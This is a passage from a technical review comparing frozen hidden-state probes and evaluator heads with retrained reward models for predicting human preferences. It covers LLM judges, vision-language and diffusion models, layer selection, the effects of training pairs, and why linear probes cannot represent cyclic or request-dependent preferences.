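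The score predicts larger gains for two reasons. When length strongly predicts the label, a judge with the opposite bias makes many mistakes, and a trained probe can learn the length cue. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the label with 98.0% accuracy. After the researchers removed these features, the remaining signal beat shuffled labels by only 8.6 points. The length-only classifier beats both probes on that benchmark, but it would be a poor judge elsewhere because it depends on labels from the benchmark it is scoring and is close to chance on JudgeBench.

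Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether better prompting could remedy such biases. They gave six judges 256 labels per benchmark and compared the lens probe with several ways of improving the verdict. On average over four benchmarks, the probe reached 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position, 60.0% for averaging both orders, and 58.1% for a majority vote over five sampled verdicts. The probe was 17 to 21 points ahead of these alternatives on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but 1 to 5 points behind them on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

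A more accurate reading can also help a judge decide when to abstain and provide better labels for training other models. A judge can abstain on pairs where its confidence is low, and on LLMBar the probe's confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than the verdict's margin. The researchers also used probe labels to train small models with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the judge's verdicts scored 46.3% on 80 test pairs. Training on probe labels raised this to 78.7%, close to the 82.5% from human labels. On RewardBench 2, probe labels improved the result by about one to three points. The LLMBar gain may partly reflect a learned preference for short answers, since the human labels there also favor them.

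### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that scores a single answer against a rubric can't favor the longer or the first of two answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore predicted that hidden states would have no advantage in this format. They tested this on 80 human scores from each of two existing benchmarks of rated answers in Indian languages.

On the first, Samiksha, the average correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' stated scores and 0.017 for the probe's. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the stated scores and −0.053 for the probe's. The probe offers no advantage, as predicted, but the stated scores don't track the human ones either. This could happen if the judges couldn't assess these answers at all, or if 80 examples were too few to train a probe. A test in which the stated scores tracked the human ones and the probe failed to improve on them would support the prediction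 much more strongly.

Other research suggests that hidden-state readers can also be useful for single answers if something other than length distorts the judge's output. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) proposes several ways to rate single answers without relying on the number a judge writes. One averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Another asks whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes". A third trains a probe on the hidden state at the position of the rating. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, those probes helped specifically where the judge's output probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the judge was right.

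### Probes against reward models and GPT-5.4

*JudgeBreak* (2026) compares probes with outside judges over a much wider range of text. Its 95 settings include creative writing, summarization, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Linear probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% pairwise accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or for GPT-5.4 prompted without examples. Despite this lead, the probes won in only 43 of the 95 settings. Choosing the best layer added 8 points on average, as much as the probes' average lead.

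The difference is largest on creative writing labeled by experts, where probes were right 96% of the time and reward models only 11% to 15%. Reversing the reward models' choices would make them right 85% to 89% of the time, so most of this gap comes from scoring the wrong kind of writing higher rather than failing to tell the texts apart. A few labeled examples would reveal this error. The probes also had an advantage unrelated to hidden states, because they were trained on labels from each setting while the reward models and the basic GPT-5.4 judge were not. Automatically optimizing the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks, but the judge remained sensitive to the order of the answers.

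No method did well where annotators disagreed. On cross-cultural preferences from the PRISM dataset and creativity judgments from Chatbot Arena, accuracy leveled off at 57%. Under the simple model of rater error described earlier, if two raters agreed on only 51% of pairs, a reader that always picked the majority answer would score 57%, so a better reader could score almost no higher.

### Retraining with the same labels

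Giving a probe and a retrained model the same labels removes the most obvious source of unfairness in comparing them. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the lens probe with LoRA this way, using four judges and 256 labels per benchmark.

| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Lens probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
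| LoRA | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

The probe's average gain is about half of LoRA's, and all of it comes from LLMBar. On the other two benchmarks, the probe is less accurate than the model's own verdict. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it loses 7.5 points, while LoRA gains 8.6. The surface-feature control covered only the probes, so LoRA may also have learned about length on LLMBar.

The lens probe also isn't the strongest frozen reader. In the larger comparison with 50 judges, the residual-stream probe beat it by 8.8 points on LLMBar and 2.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A stronger reader might have closed part of the gap with LoRA, but the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is large.

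Full fine-tuning produced the opposite ranking. The researchers retrained every weight of the judge, Mistral-Small-24B, on 3,349 labels from four benchmarks and fitted the lens probe to the same labels. On 590 test pairs, the probe scored 75.3%, the original judge 70.0% and the retrained judge 65.9%. The probe's lead over the original judge is statistically clear in a paired test (interval 1.7 to 8.3 points). The researchers couldn't run that test against the retrained judge because they hadn't kept its individual predictions, but a gap of 9.4 points is unlikely to be sampling error alone.

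However, the retrained judge is a weak comparison because it did worse than the untouched one. Nearly all of the drop came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the remaining pairs, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.0% to 71.5%, still below the probe's 78.1%. LoRA had improved accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF with far fewer labels, so the training recipe or data mixture probably caused the drop, not retraining itself. The researchers didn't tune the default settings, and they don't claim that a probe would beat a well-tuned model.

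The probe takes 164 bytes to store, compared with 94 gigabytes for the retrained judge, and it leaves the original model intact for other work. It still has to run the large model twice for each new pair, once in each order, so scoring takes no less compute than using the order-averaged verdict.

### What more labels buy

An older experiment shows how the comparison between frozen and retrained models changes over a much larger range of label counts. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from the two-billion-parameter model gemma-2B-it. One version kept the model frozen and trained a nonlinear head with 1,024 intermediate units. Another trained a head and also updated the model with LoRA. They trained all versions on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested them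 on held-out pairs from that collection and on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, whose prompts and replies differ from the training data.

GRM also retrains the model but is designed to preserve what the model learned before. A new reward head starts with random weights, so the first updates can push the hidden states toward whatever suits a random head and damage useful features. GRM limits this drift by keeping the model's text-output step and training it to continue predicting the preferred replies.

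| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen, nonlinear head | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | LoRA | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen, nonlinear head | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | LoRA | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen, nonlinear head | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
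| 400,000 | LoRA | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

At 8,000 pairs, ordinary retraining gained 3.9 points on familiar data and lost 3.7 on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining damages features that help with unfamiliar data, but the retrained and frozen versions practically tied on MT-Bench, which weakens that evidence. With 40,000 or more pairs, retraining beat the frozen head on all three tests, and GRM beat it at every size. Freezing the model is therefore not the only way to preserve accuracy on unfamiliar data, nor the most effective in this experiment.

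The frozen head barely benefited from extra labels. Fifty times as many pairs raised its accuracy on Unified-Feedback from 62.2% to 63.8%, while LoRA went from 66.1% to 72.1%, widening the gap from 3.9 points to 8.3. The head was nonlinear, so the plateau can't be due to the limits of a weighted sum. More likely, a small head couldn't extract enough of the relevant information from these states, though a different layer or learned pooling might have helped.

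Newer experiments with small label sets give mixed results. With about 1,000 pairs, the frozen SparseRM reader discussed earlier beat most of the LoRA-trained alternatives. Maiya and colleagues also found a frozen probe ahead of retraining with 5,000 labels, but Mukherjee and Sitaram found LoRA ahead with only 256. Label count alone can't explain these results. Maiya and colleagues' probe read the full difference between two hidden states, while Mukherjee and Sitaram's had a single number per layer. The retraining recipes and tasks also differed.

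The number of labels is still a reasonable first guide to choosing a method. Without labels, averaging the model's verdict over both orders takes little extra effort, and an unsupervised probe on contrast pairs may improve on it. With a few hundred to a few thousand labels, a probe and LoRA are both plausible, and it makes sense to compare them on held-out pairs that share no texts with the training set. A probe has the better chance where the verdict follows a surface cue that people's preferences don't, and it is the natural choice if the model has to stay unchanged. With tens of thousands of labels or more, the evidence favors retraining, preferably while limiting changes to the original hidden states if the scorer will be used on unfamiliar data.

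## Which layer should be read, and how much do the training pairs decide?

Anyone using a frozen reader still has to choose a layer to read and a set of pairs to train on. Li and colleagues varied both, using a linear head on frozen Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The head scores a reply as w·h, with no constant term, where h is the average of one layer's hidden states over the reply's tokens.

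In each training pair, the preferred text is a real image caption and the rejected text is usually an altered copy. Among the 15,000 pairs, about two thirds of the rejected captions have words for color, number, size or position swapped, which leaves the length unchanged. Another 17% end with the tail of a different image's caption, 10% have their sentences reordered and some dropped, and 8% are whole captions of other images. No annotator is needed, and a computer can make 22,000 of these edits in ten seconds.

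Training takes the pairs in groups of eight and compares every real caption in a group with every rejected one, so only eight of the 64 comparisons are between a caption and its own altered copy.

### The best layer lies below the top

The best layer was four below the top in the 2B model, six below in the 4B model, and twelve below in the 8B and 32B models. It was also twelve below the top in GLM-4.1V-9B, which belongs to a different model family. These layers are between 67% and 86% of the way up their networks, and several neighboring layers did about as well. The last layers may do worse because they specialize in predicting the next token and keep less information that is useful when averaged over the whole reply, but the experiment doesn't test this.

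The 4B model shows how much the choice can matter. The table's first column of figures covers five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. It leaves out simple visual questions and a bias category in which the heads' scores mostly follow reply length.

| Layer read in the 4B model | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | Multimodal RewardBench, all | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, hallucination |
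|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six below the top | 63.3% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| Last | 57.5% | 69.6% | 65.9% | 70.0% |

The gain is 5.8 points on the five categories but only 2.1 on VL-RewardBench as a whole. For GLM-4.1V-9B, using the better layer added 6.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 0.4 points on VL-RewardBench, a difference of five pairs out of 1,247.

Li and colleagues chose the layers by their accuracy on the five categories, which probably explains part of this difference. Suppose ten layers all have a true accuracy of 60% and a researcher tests each on 1,000 pairs. Chance typically moves each result by about 1.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 62.4% on average. Real layers share much of their error because they are tested on the same pairs, so the inflation is smaller. The choice can also have a systematic effect, because the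 layer that suits one benchmark's mix of questions may not suit another's.

Human labels influence the reader through the choice of layer, even though they train none of its weights. Choosing one of 36 layers conveys only about five bits of information, far too little to memorize a benchmark. But because the benchmark guided a design decision, it is now development data and no longer an independent test of the finished reader. Li and colleagues treat Multimodal RewardBench as development data and rely on VL-RewardBench and a third benchmark, MMRB2, for evidence that the reader works elsewhere. The eight points that *JudgeBreak*'s probes gained from layer selection are likewise trustworthy only if the pairs used for selection were separate from those used for testing.

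A quick search over layers can also mislead. Li and colleagues searched by briefly training a head on stored states from every layer. Reading only the last token beat averaging for the 4B, 8B and 32B models in that search, but it lost by 7.5 points in the one full training run that tested it.

By comparison, most training settings hardly mattered. Changing the form of the loss, using four times as many pairs, doubling the number of steps, or presenting easy pairs first moved the 2B head's benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

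### How the pairs determine the weights

For a linear head, it is possible to write down how the training pairs set the weights. Let d be the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected replies in a pair. Training with a penalty on large weights minimizes

L(w) = average of [−log σ(β w·d)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where β scales the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so each pair contributes −β σ(−β w·d) d to the slope of the loss, and the penalty contributes λw. The slope is zero at the minimum, which gives

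w = (β/λ) × average of [σ(−β w·d) d].

The factor σ(−β w·d) is the probability that the trained head assigns to the wrong order. The learned weights w are therefore β/λ times the average of the pairs' difference vectors, each multiplied by this probability. Because w appears on both sides, the formula describes the unique solution but does not give it directly.

As a toy example, suppose one coordinate of the hidden state drops by 1 when an edit makes a color wrong, and the other drops by 1 when an edit makes a number wrong. The difference vectors are then (1, 0) for color pairs and (0, 1) for number pairs. With β = 1, λ = 0.1 and nine color pairs for every number pair, the weights are (1.56, 0.40). Their ratio is about four to one instead of nine to one because the head's predictions are less confident on the number pairs, so each of those pairs has more influence on the weights. With nine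 number pairs for every color pair, the weights are (0.40, 1.56).

Both heads rank every color pair and every number pair correctly, so both would score 100% on a benchmark made of such pairs. Their rankings differ only when one caption has the right color and the wrong number while the other has the reverse. The head trained mostly on color pairs then ranks the caption with the right color higher, and the other head ranks the one with the right number higher.

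The usual optimizer, AdamW, rescales each coordinate's updates according to the sizes of its past gradients, so training can settle on somewhat different weights from those the formula predicts. Li and colleagues therefore measure what their heads learned instead of relying on the formula.

### Two heads with the same score

The same thing happened with real captions. Li and colleagues ranked their edits by how much each lowered the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption matches an image. They trained one 2B head on the quarter of edits with the largest drops and another on the quarter with almost no drop. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the heads scored 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's 749 hallucination pairs, they scored 78.4% and 72.0%, a gap of 6.4 points that is unlikely to be sampling error. The order reversed on 317 reasoning pairs, where they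 scored 56.8% and 63.4%, though that gap is less certain. With the 4B model, the heads differed by 1.6 points on the five categories and 4.4 on hallucination.

It is less clear what distinguishes the two sets of edits, because the split separates late edits from early ones as well as subtle edits from obvious ones. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, while the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit comes after CLIP's cutoff and the drop is exactly zero. The quarter with almost no drop comes from those pairs. Since the language model processes text from left to right, an early edit can change the states of every later token and shift the average more. Edit position therefore complicates the explanation, but the two heads still differ because of their training pairs.

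The same training pairs can produce different heads on different models. In the bias category, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. In repeated short runs, the 2B head's scores fell as replies got longer (a correlation of −0.57), while the 8B head's rose (0.44). Most of the edits preserve length, but this didn't keep length out of the score. In each group, 56 of the 64 comparisons involve captions of different images, whose lengths also differ. Those comparisons can give length a positive or negative weight, depending on how each model represents it.

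### Pairs that teach the wrong distinction

In one experiment, the rejected caption in every pair came from another image. A 2B model reached 99% accuracy on such pairs but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 56.3% from ranking replies by their probability under the untrained model. The 2B model was fully fine-tuned, so the result isn't direct evidence about a head trained on a frozen model.

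A frozen head did show the same pattern with generated images. When trained on pairs whose rejected image came from an unrelated prompt, the head was right on 93% to 100% of held-out pairs of the same kind. On MMRB2's text-to-image pairs it scored 52.7%, below the 53.2% from always giving the more common answer. Training on pairs generated from the same random seed and two slightly different prompts raised the MMRB2 score to 56.0%. The gain is modest, but the training task was much harder, with held-out accuracy between 79% and 85%.

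When the rejected caption in each training pair describes an unrelated scene, the probe or evaluator head learns to recognize the topic. A caption about a beach is wrong for a photograph of a kitchen, however accurately it describes the beach. If captions on all topics are accurate equally often, accuracy doesn't distinguish preferred captions from rejected ones, so training doesn't reward it. Making the rejected caption by changing one fact in the preferred one keeps the topic the same, so accuracy becomes the useful difference.

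Li and colleagues also trained a 2B head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. They conclude that the head had learned to tell human writing from model writing, which hurts accuracy when models wrote both replies.

Training pairs better suited to a particular use can lower benchmark accuracy. Li and colleagues retrained the 2B head on 3,462 pairs of answers from the models whose answers it would later score, using automatic checks to label each answer right or wrong. They then used the head to choose the best of 16 captions. The share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image was 5.1 points lower (interval 3.1 to 7.1) than among the models' default captions. But the head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, so anyone choosing by benchmark score would have picked the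 original head, which was worse at this task. The automatic check for missing objects supplied both the training labels and the final measurement, so the captions may not be better in other ways.

### Where the frozen head falls short

On VL-RewardBench, the 32B head scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Prompting the same 32B model to judge both replies gives a more direct comparison, which Li and colleagues ran only on MMRB2. There, the prompted model averaged 64.6% over four tasks and the head averaged 59.9%. The prompted model has to write out a judgment for each order of the two replies, while the head needs one pass per reply. The head was trained only on captions, but most MMRB2 tasks have replies that contain images, so the 4.7-point gap doesn't measure what a head trained on suitable pairs could do.

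Frozen heads also did poorly when trained on RLAIF-V, a curated set of preference pairs labeled by AI feedback. The comparison below uses the 2B model and 15,000 pairs of each kind. Its last column excludes the 326 VL-RewardBench pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V's training data.

| Training pairs | What trains | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench, all | Five categories | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
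|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | Linear head | 82.0% | 67.3% | 57.4% | 74.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Linear head | 55.1% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Language model and head | 63.7% | 68.6% | 61.3% | 72.7% |

Unfreezing the model gains 11 points on the whole of Multimodal RewardBench and 7 on the five categories. The second figure is safer because it excludes the length-driven bias category. On new RLAIF-V pairs, the frozen head is barely better than chance. Retraining reaches only 63.7%, so the labels are hard to predict by any method, but a linear head on this layer misses much of what is predictable. The frozen head does better when trained on the simple caption edits, although the comparison matches only the number of pairs. The captions are about 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V replies, so they give the head more text to learn from.

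These results weaken a common argument for linear probes, that such a simple probe can only detect what the model already represents. A linear head can memorize less than a large network, but it still has thousands of possible directions to read. Which one it reads depends on the training pairs, so its accuracy reflects both the hidden states and the pairs.

### Image generators and the choice of noise level

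Image generation models also have hidden states, and researchers have used them to predict which of two images people prefer. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Current models usually work on a latent, a compressed version of the image. At each step, a network takes in the noisy latent, the prompt and the noise level, and computes hidden states layer by layer. Building a reader therefore requires choosing a noise level as well as a layer and a pooling method. People usually compare finished images, so researchers add noise to the latents of both images in a labeled pair and keep the label.

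The Latent Reward Model, from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), averages the network's features over the image and compares them with features of the prompt. Training updates both the image network and the text encoder, so the model doesn't read from a frozen network. It also depends heavily on the choice of training pairs. Heavy noise can hide the fine detail that made people prefer an image, which makes the label misleading. The researchers therefore used automatic scores for beauty and fit to the prompt to select 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. When they required the preferred image to win on every score, the model gave too much weight to beauty and too little to the prompt, but when they relaxed the beauty requirement further, it stopped responding to beauty.

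Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tested how much adapting the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, improves a preference head. Their head uses a set of learned query vectors, each producing a separate weighted average of the image and text states. With the generator frozen, the head averaged 70.3% over four benchmarks. Training low-rank adapters in the generator along with the head raised the average to 71.5%.

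Replacing the learned queries with plain averaging lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 71.0%. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing learned aggregation with a linear reader, but it isn't a clean test. The 71.5% matches the result with adapters, so training could apparently adjust the generator's states to suit the averaging. The gap could be larger with a frozen generator. Widening the range from 8 layers to 20 had a larger effect, raising average accuracy from 68.1% to 72.8%.

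Accuracy was highest at middle noise levels, between 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise. The noise levels used in training mattered even more. On HPDv3, the dataset that supplied the training pairs, a reader trained only on clean latents scored 74.4%, almost as high as the 75.1% for one trained at all noise levels. On the older HPDv2, the clean-only reader scored 59.2% and the other 78.7%, so testing only on HPDv3 would have missed nearly all of this difference.

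Training data also complicate the comparison with the Latent Reward Model. With SDXL as the generator for both, the newer reader averaged 71.6% and the Latent Reward Model 61.7%. The gap was 21 points on HPDv3, where only the newer reader had trained on similar pairs, and half a point on the ImageReward benchmark. Liu and colleagues credit their way of modeling noise, but the two readers also trained on different pairs.

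### Depth in an image generator, and early signals

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how preference information varies with depth in an image generator. They add very little noise, average the image tokens' states at each of four layers, and feed the averages to a nonlinear head. In the frozen version, the head has about 10 million parameters.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 model | What trains | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
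|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 2.5 billion parameters | Generator and head | 57.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Large, 8.1 billion | Head only | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| Large, 8.1 billion | Generator and head | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

Freezing the large model lowers accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points, though it is still about as accurate as the fully trained smaller model. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the frozen version scored only 1.2 points below the adapted one, but the adaptation was lighter and the head could weight tokens individually. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences matters.

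When a head reads a single layer, its accuracy on HPDv3 rises from 58.7% at the lowest layer to 72.0% at layer 24 of 38, then falls toward the top. The best layer is about two thirds of the way up, as in the 8B Qwen3-VL model. Combining two layers reached at most 72.7%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that different depths hold complementary information, but the gain over the best single layer is only 0.7 points and may partly be luck, because they compared many layers and pairs of layers on the same benchmark. They report only nonlinear heads on these states, so their results don't show how much of the preference information a linear head would miss.

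Similar heads can also read preference from video generators. *Through the PRISM* (2026) freezes video diffusion models, including CogVideoX and Wan2.1, and trains a head that uses learned queries to combine their hidden states. It reports the best preference accuracy among the methods it tested on noisy latents, so a system can discard weak candidates before generation finishes.

Early selection is also possible with image models. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained nonlinear probes on an unmodified generator's states after 20% of the generation process. The probes' scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the scores that ImageReward, an automatic judge trained on human comparisons, later gave the finished images. Continuing only the most promising of five candidates cut computation by about 64%. However, in tests by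 Yang and colleagues, ImageReward agreed with human choices on only 65.1% of the pairs in its own benchmark and 58.6% of those in HPDv3, so even a perfect prediction of its score would often fail to identify the image people prefer.

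## What can a linear probe not express about a comparison?

Choosing a better layer or better training pairs changes a linear probe's weights, but the probe is still a weighted sum. It therefore cannot express some comparisons, however much information the hidden states contain.

### One score for each reply

Let h_A and h_B be the hidden states of two replies to the same request, and let w be the weights of a probe trained on their difference. Coordinate i contributes wᵢ(h_A,i − h_B,i) to the score, which equals wᵢh_A,i − wᵢh_B,i. Adding up all the coordinates gives

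w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B.

On the right side, the comparison is a score for A minus a score for B, and neither score depends on the other reply. A probe trained on single replies also ranks a pair by comparing two separate scores. Kirin's two linear probes could therefore have learned the same rankings, and they differ only in how they were trained. One learned from 32,000 differences and the other from 64,000 separately labeled replies, with a weaker penalty on large weights. The two kinds of training worked about equally well (61.5% and 60.8% accuracy). This result can't show whether preference is a property of each reply or a relation between the two, because neither probe could have expressed a relation.

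The single-reply probe labels individual replies correctly only 54.9% of the time. Ranking is easier partly because it uses two scores. If the scores of a pair were independent and normally distributed, 54.9% on single replies would correspond to about 57% on pairs. The rest of the improvement on pairs probably arises because the shared conversation shifts both scores in the same direction, and subtracting one score from the other largely cancels that shift.

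Any coordinate with the same value in both states cancels when one state is subtracted from the other. Averaging over tokens can prevent this. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for every token of a 100-token conversation and 0 for every token of the replies. Its average is 0.67 with a 50-token reply and 0.50 with a 100-token reply. The coordinate describes only the conversation, but the difference between the averages now depends on reply length. Kirin's averages include the conversation, so reply length can affect them in this way.

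Adding a constant to a probe on differences biases it toward one position. The score becomes w·(h_A − h_B) + b, and a positive b favors whichever reply comes first. If w·(h_A − h_B) is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, so the first reply wins both times. Kirin's probe on differences has no constant. In a probe trained on single replies, a constant doesn't affect the comparison because it adds the same amount to both scores.

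Giving each reply a single score also makes rankings transitive, so if A outranks B and B outranks C, A must outrank C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores also determine how often A beats C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so A leads C by about 2 and should win 88% of the time. A nonlinear head that scores replies separately has the same restriction, and so does an ordinary reward model.

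The identity applies only when the model processes each reply separately, so it doesn't cover Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, which read both replies in one prompt.

### Three replies in a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To rank all three pairs correctly, a linear probe that gives each response a score s would need s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) to be positive. These differences always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and the probe gets at most two of the three pairs right.

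Training may not even produce a probe that ranks two of the three pairs correctly. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 rank the first two pairs correctly, with a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31 on each, but the loss on the third pair is 2.13, for an average of 0.92. Giving all three replies the same score lowers the average to 0.69, which is the lowest possible if the three pairs are equally common. The trained probe therefore ends up scoring all three replies the same, because the added loss from ranking one pair wrongly by a wide margin is larger than the reduction from ranking the other two correctly.

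Preferences can also have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preference strengths into a linear part and a cyclic part. With three replies, for example, the linear part might put A ahead of B by α and B ahead of C by α, and so A ahead of C by 2α. The cyclic part adds β to each of the first two leads and subtracts β from the third. A's lead over C is then 2α − β, so the preferences stay transitive as long as α is greater than β/2.

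When α and β are both 1, the three leads are 2, 2 and 1. A linear probe can rank every pair correctly here, but it can't reproduce these leads, because it must make A's lead over C equal to the sum of the other two. This error would show up in the loss but not in pairwise accuracy.

### When the better reply depends on the request

A linear probe can also fail to capture a much more ordinary kind of preference. Suppose people prefer a detailed reply when the request asks for detail and a brief one when it asks for brevity. Let a be +1 for a request for detail and −1 for a request for brevity, and let b be +1 for a detailed reply and −1 for a brief one. People then prefer the reply with the larger product ab.

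| Request | ab for the detailed reply | ab for the brief reply | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for detail (a = +1) | +1 | −1 | Detailed |
| Asks for brevity (a = −1) | −1 | +1 | Brief |

A linear probe on a and b computes w₁a + w₂b, where a depends on the request and b on how detailed the reply is. Both replies answer the same request, so the first term cancels, and the detailed reply's score minus the other's is always 2w₂. If w₂ is positive, the probe always picks the detailed reply and is right only when the request asks for detail. If half the requests ask for detail, its accuracy is 50%, even though the hidden states contain everything needed to rank every pair correctly.

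A small nonlinear head can compute the product as

ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1.

This takes two intermediate values with negative results set to zero, as in Rane and colleagues' head. The head scores each reply separately and is right every time. A nonlinear head can therefore solve this problem without comparing the replies directly, but no head that scores replies separately can represent a cycle of preferences.

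The linear probe also succeeds if the model has already computed ab and represents it as a direction in its hidden states. A language model processes the reply after the request, so its layers can compute whether the reply fits the request. A linear probe near 50% accuracy could therefore mean that the layer represents a and b but not their product. It is a separate question whether a head that computes the product itself is still reading the model or is learning the task.

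Interactions like this one could explain why Kirin's per-reply network beats a linear probe on the same inputs by 2.3 points, but the experiment doesn't identify which features the network combines.

### Does it help to read both replies together?

In the first version of the preprint, Kirin argued that Ouro stores preference as a comparison between replies. Kirin has since withdrawn the evidence for that claim and tested it again with two small nonlinear networks. Ouro processes each reply separately, so the networks can test only whether the relation between the two replies' hidden states helps predict the choice.

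The per-reply network computes f(h_A) − f(h_B). The pair network, g, takes both states, their difference and their coordinate-by-coordinate product as input. Its score is ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)], so swapping the replies reverses the sign, as it does for the per-reply network. Kirin otherwise set up both networks the same way.

Kirin set the rule for judging the result after seeing the linear probes' accuracy but before training either network. The pair network's lead would count as an advantage if its whole 95% interval lay above zero. If the whole interval lay below one point, the conclusion would be no advantage above one point. Any other result would be unresolved.

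| Comparison | Pair network's lead in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-Thinking, last loop (main test) | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.4) | Unresolved |
| Ouro-Thinking, all four loops | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.4) | No advantage above one point |
| Ouro-RLTT | 0.0 (−0.7 to 0.7) | No advantage above one point |

In the main test, the per-reply network reached 64.9% and the pair network 65.6%, a difference of about 56 pairs out of 8,000. Shrinking the pair network to the per-reply network's size left its lead almost unchanged, at 0.65 points (−0.05 to 1.36), so the lead doesn't seem to come from extra parameters. The secondary comparisons are evidence against a large advantage for these networks, but they don't rule out a small one. Four times as many test pairs would roughly halve the width of the intervals.

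More data would not settle how the model represents preference. If the pair network clearly outperformed the linear probe, that could be because the network had learned to make the comparison itself, and a clear tie would apply only to this family of small networks.

The dataset also limits the test, because HH-RLHF records a choice between two final replies to a conversation, while a cycle requires at least three replies to the same request. If no reply appears in more than one pair, it is always possible to score each reply separately and rank every pair correctly. If the pair network did better on such data, that might show that reading both replies makes the task easier to learn, but it could not show that people's preferences are cyclic.

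### Scores that allow cycles

A probe or evaluator head can represent cyclic preferences if its score for a pair of replies isn't just the difference between two separate scores. The simplest method is to put both replies into one prompt and train a classifier on the resulting hidden states. This requires a separate run of the model for every pair, or 120 runs for 16 candidate replies, and the classifier's answer can depend on the order of the replies.

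Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that avoids both problems. It gives each reply a short vector instead of a single score. In the two-dimensional case, with vectors (x_A, y_A) and (x_B, y_B), the score for A over B is

s(A, B) = x_A y_B − y_A x_B.

This score is antisymmetric, so swapping the replies reverses its sign. It is also bilinear, which means it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. The model needs to run only once per reply because the resulting vectors can be combined in any pairing.

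Three vectors of length 1, spaced at equal angles around a circle, can represent a cycle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The scores for A over B, B over C and C over A are then all 0.87, which gives A, B and C each a 70% chance of beating the next. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every reply's second coordinate is 1, so the formula becomes x_A − x_B, the difference between the two replies' scores.

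Longer vectors add more such planes, each with its own score, and the model sums the scores with weights that depend on the request. Zhang and colleagues prove that k planes can represent any antisymmetric table of scores among k replies. The idea predates language models, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a generalization of classical utility theory that allows cyclic preferences.

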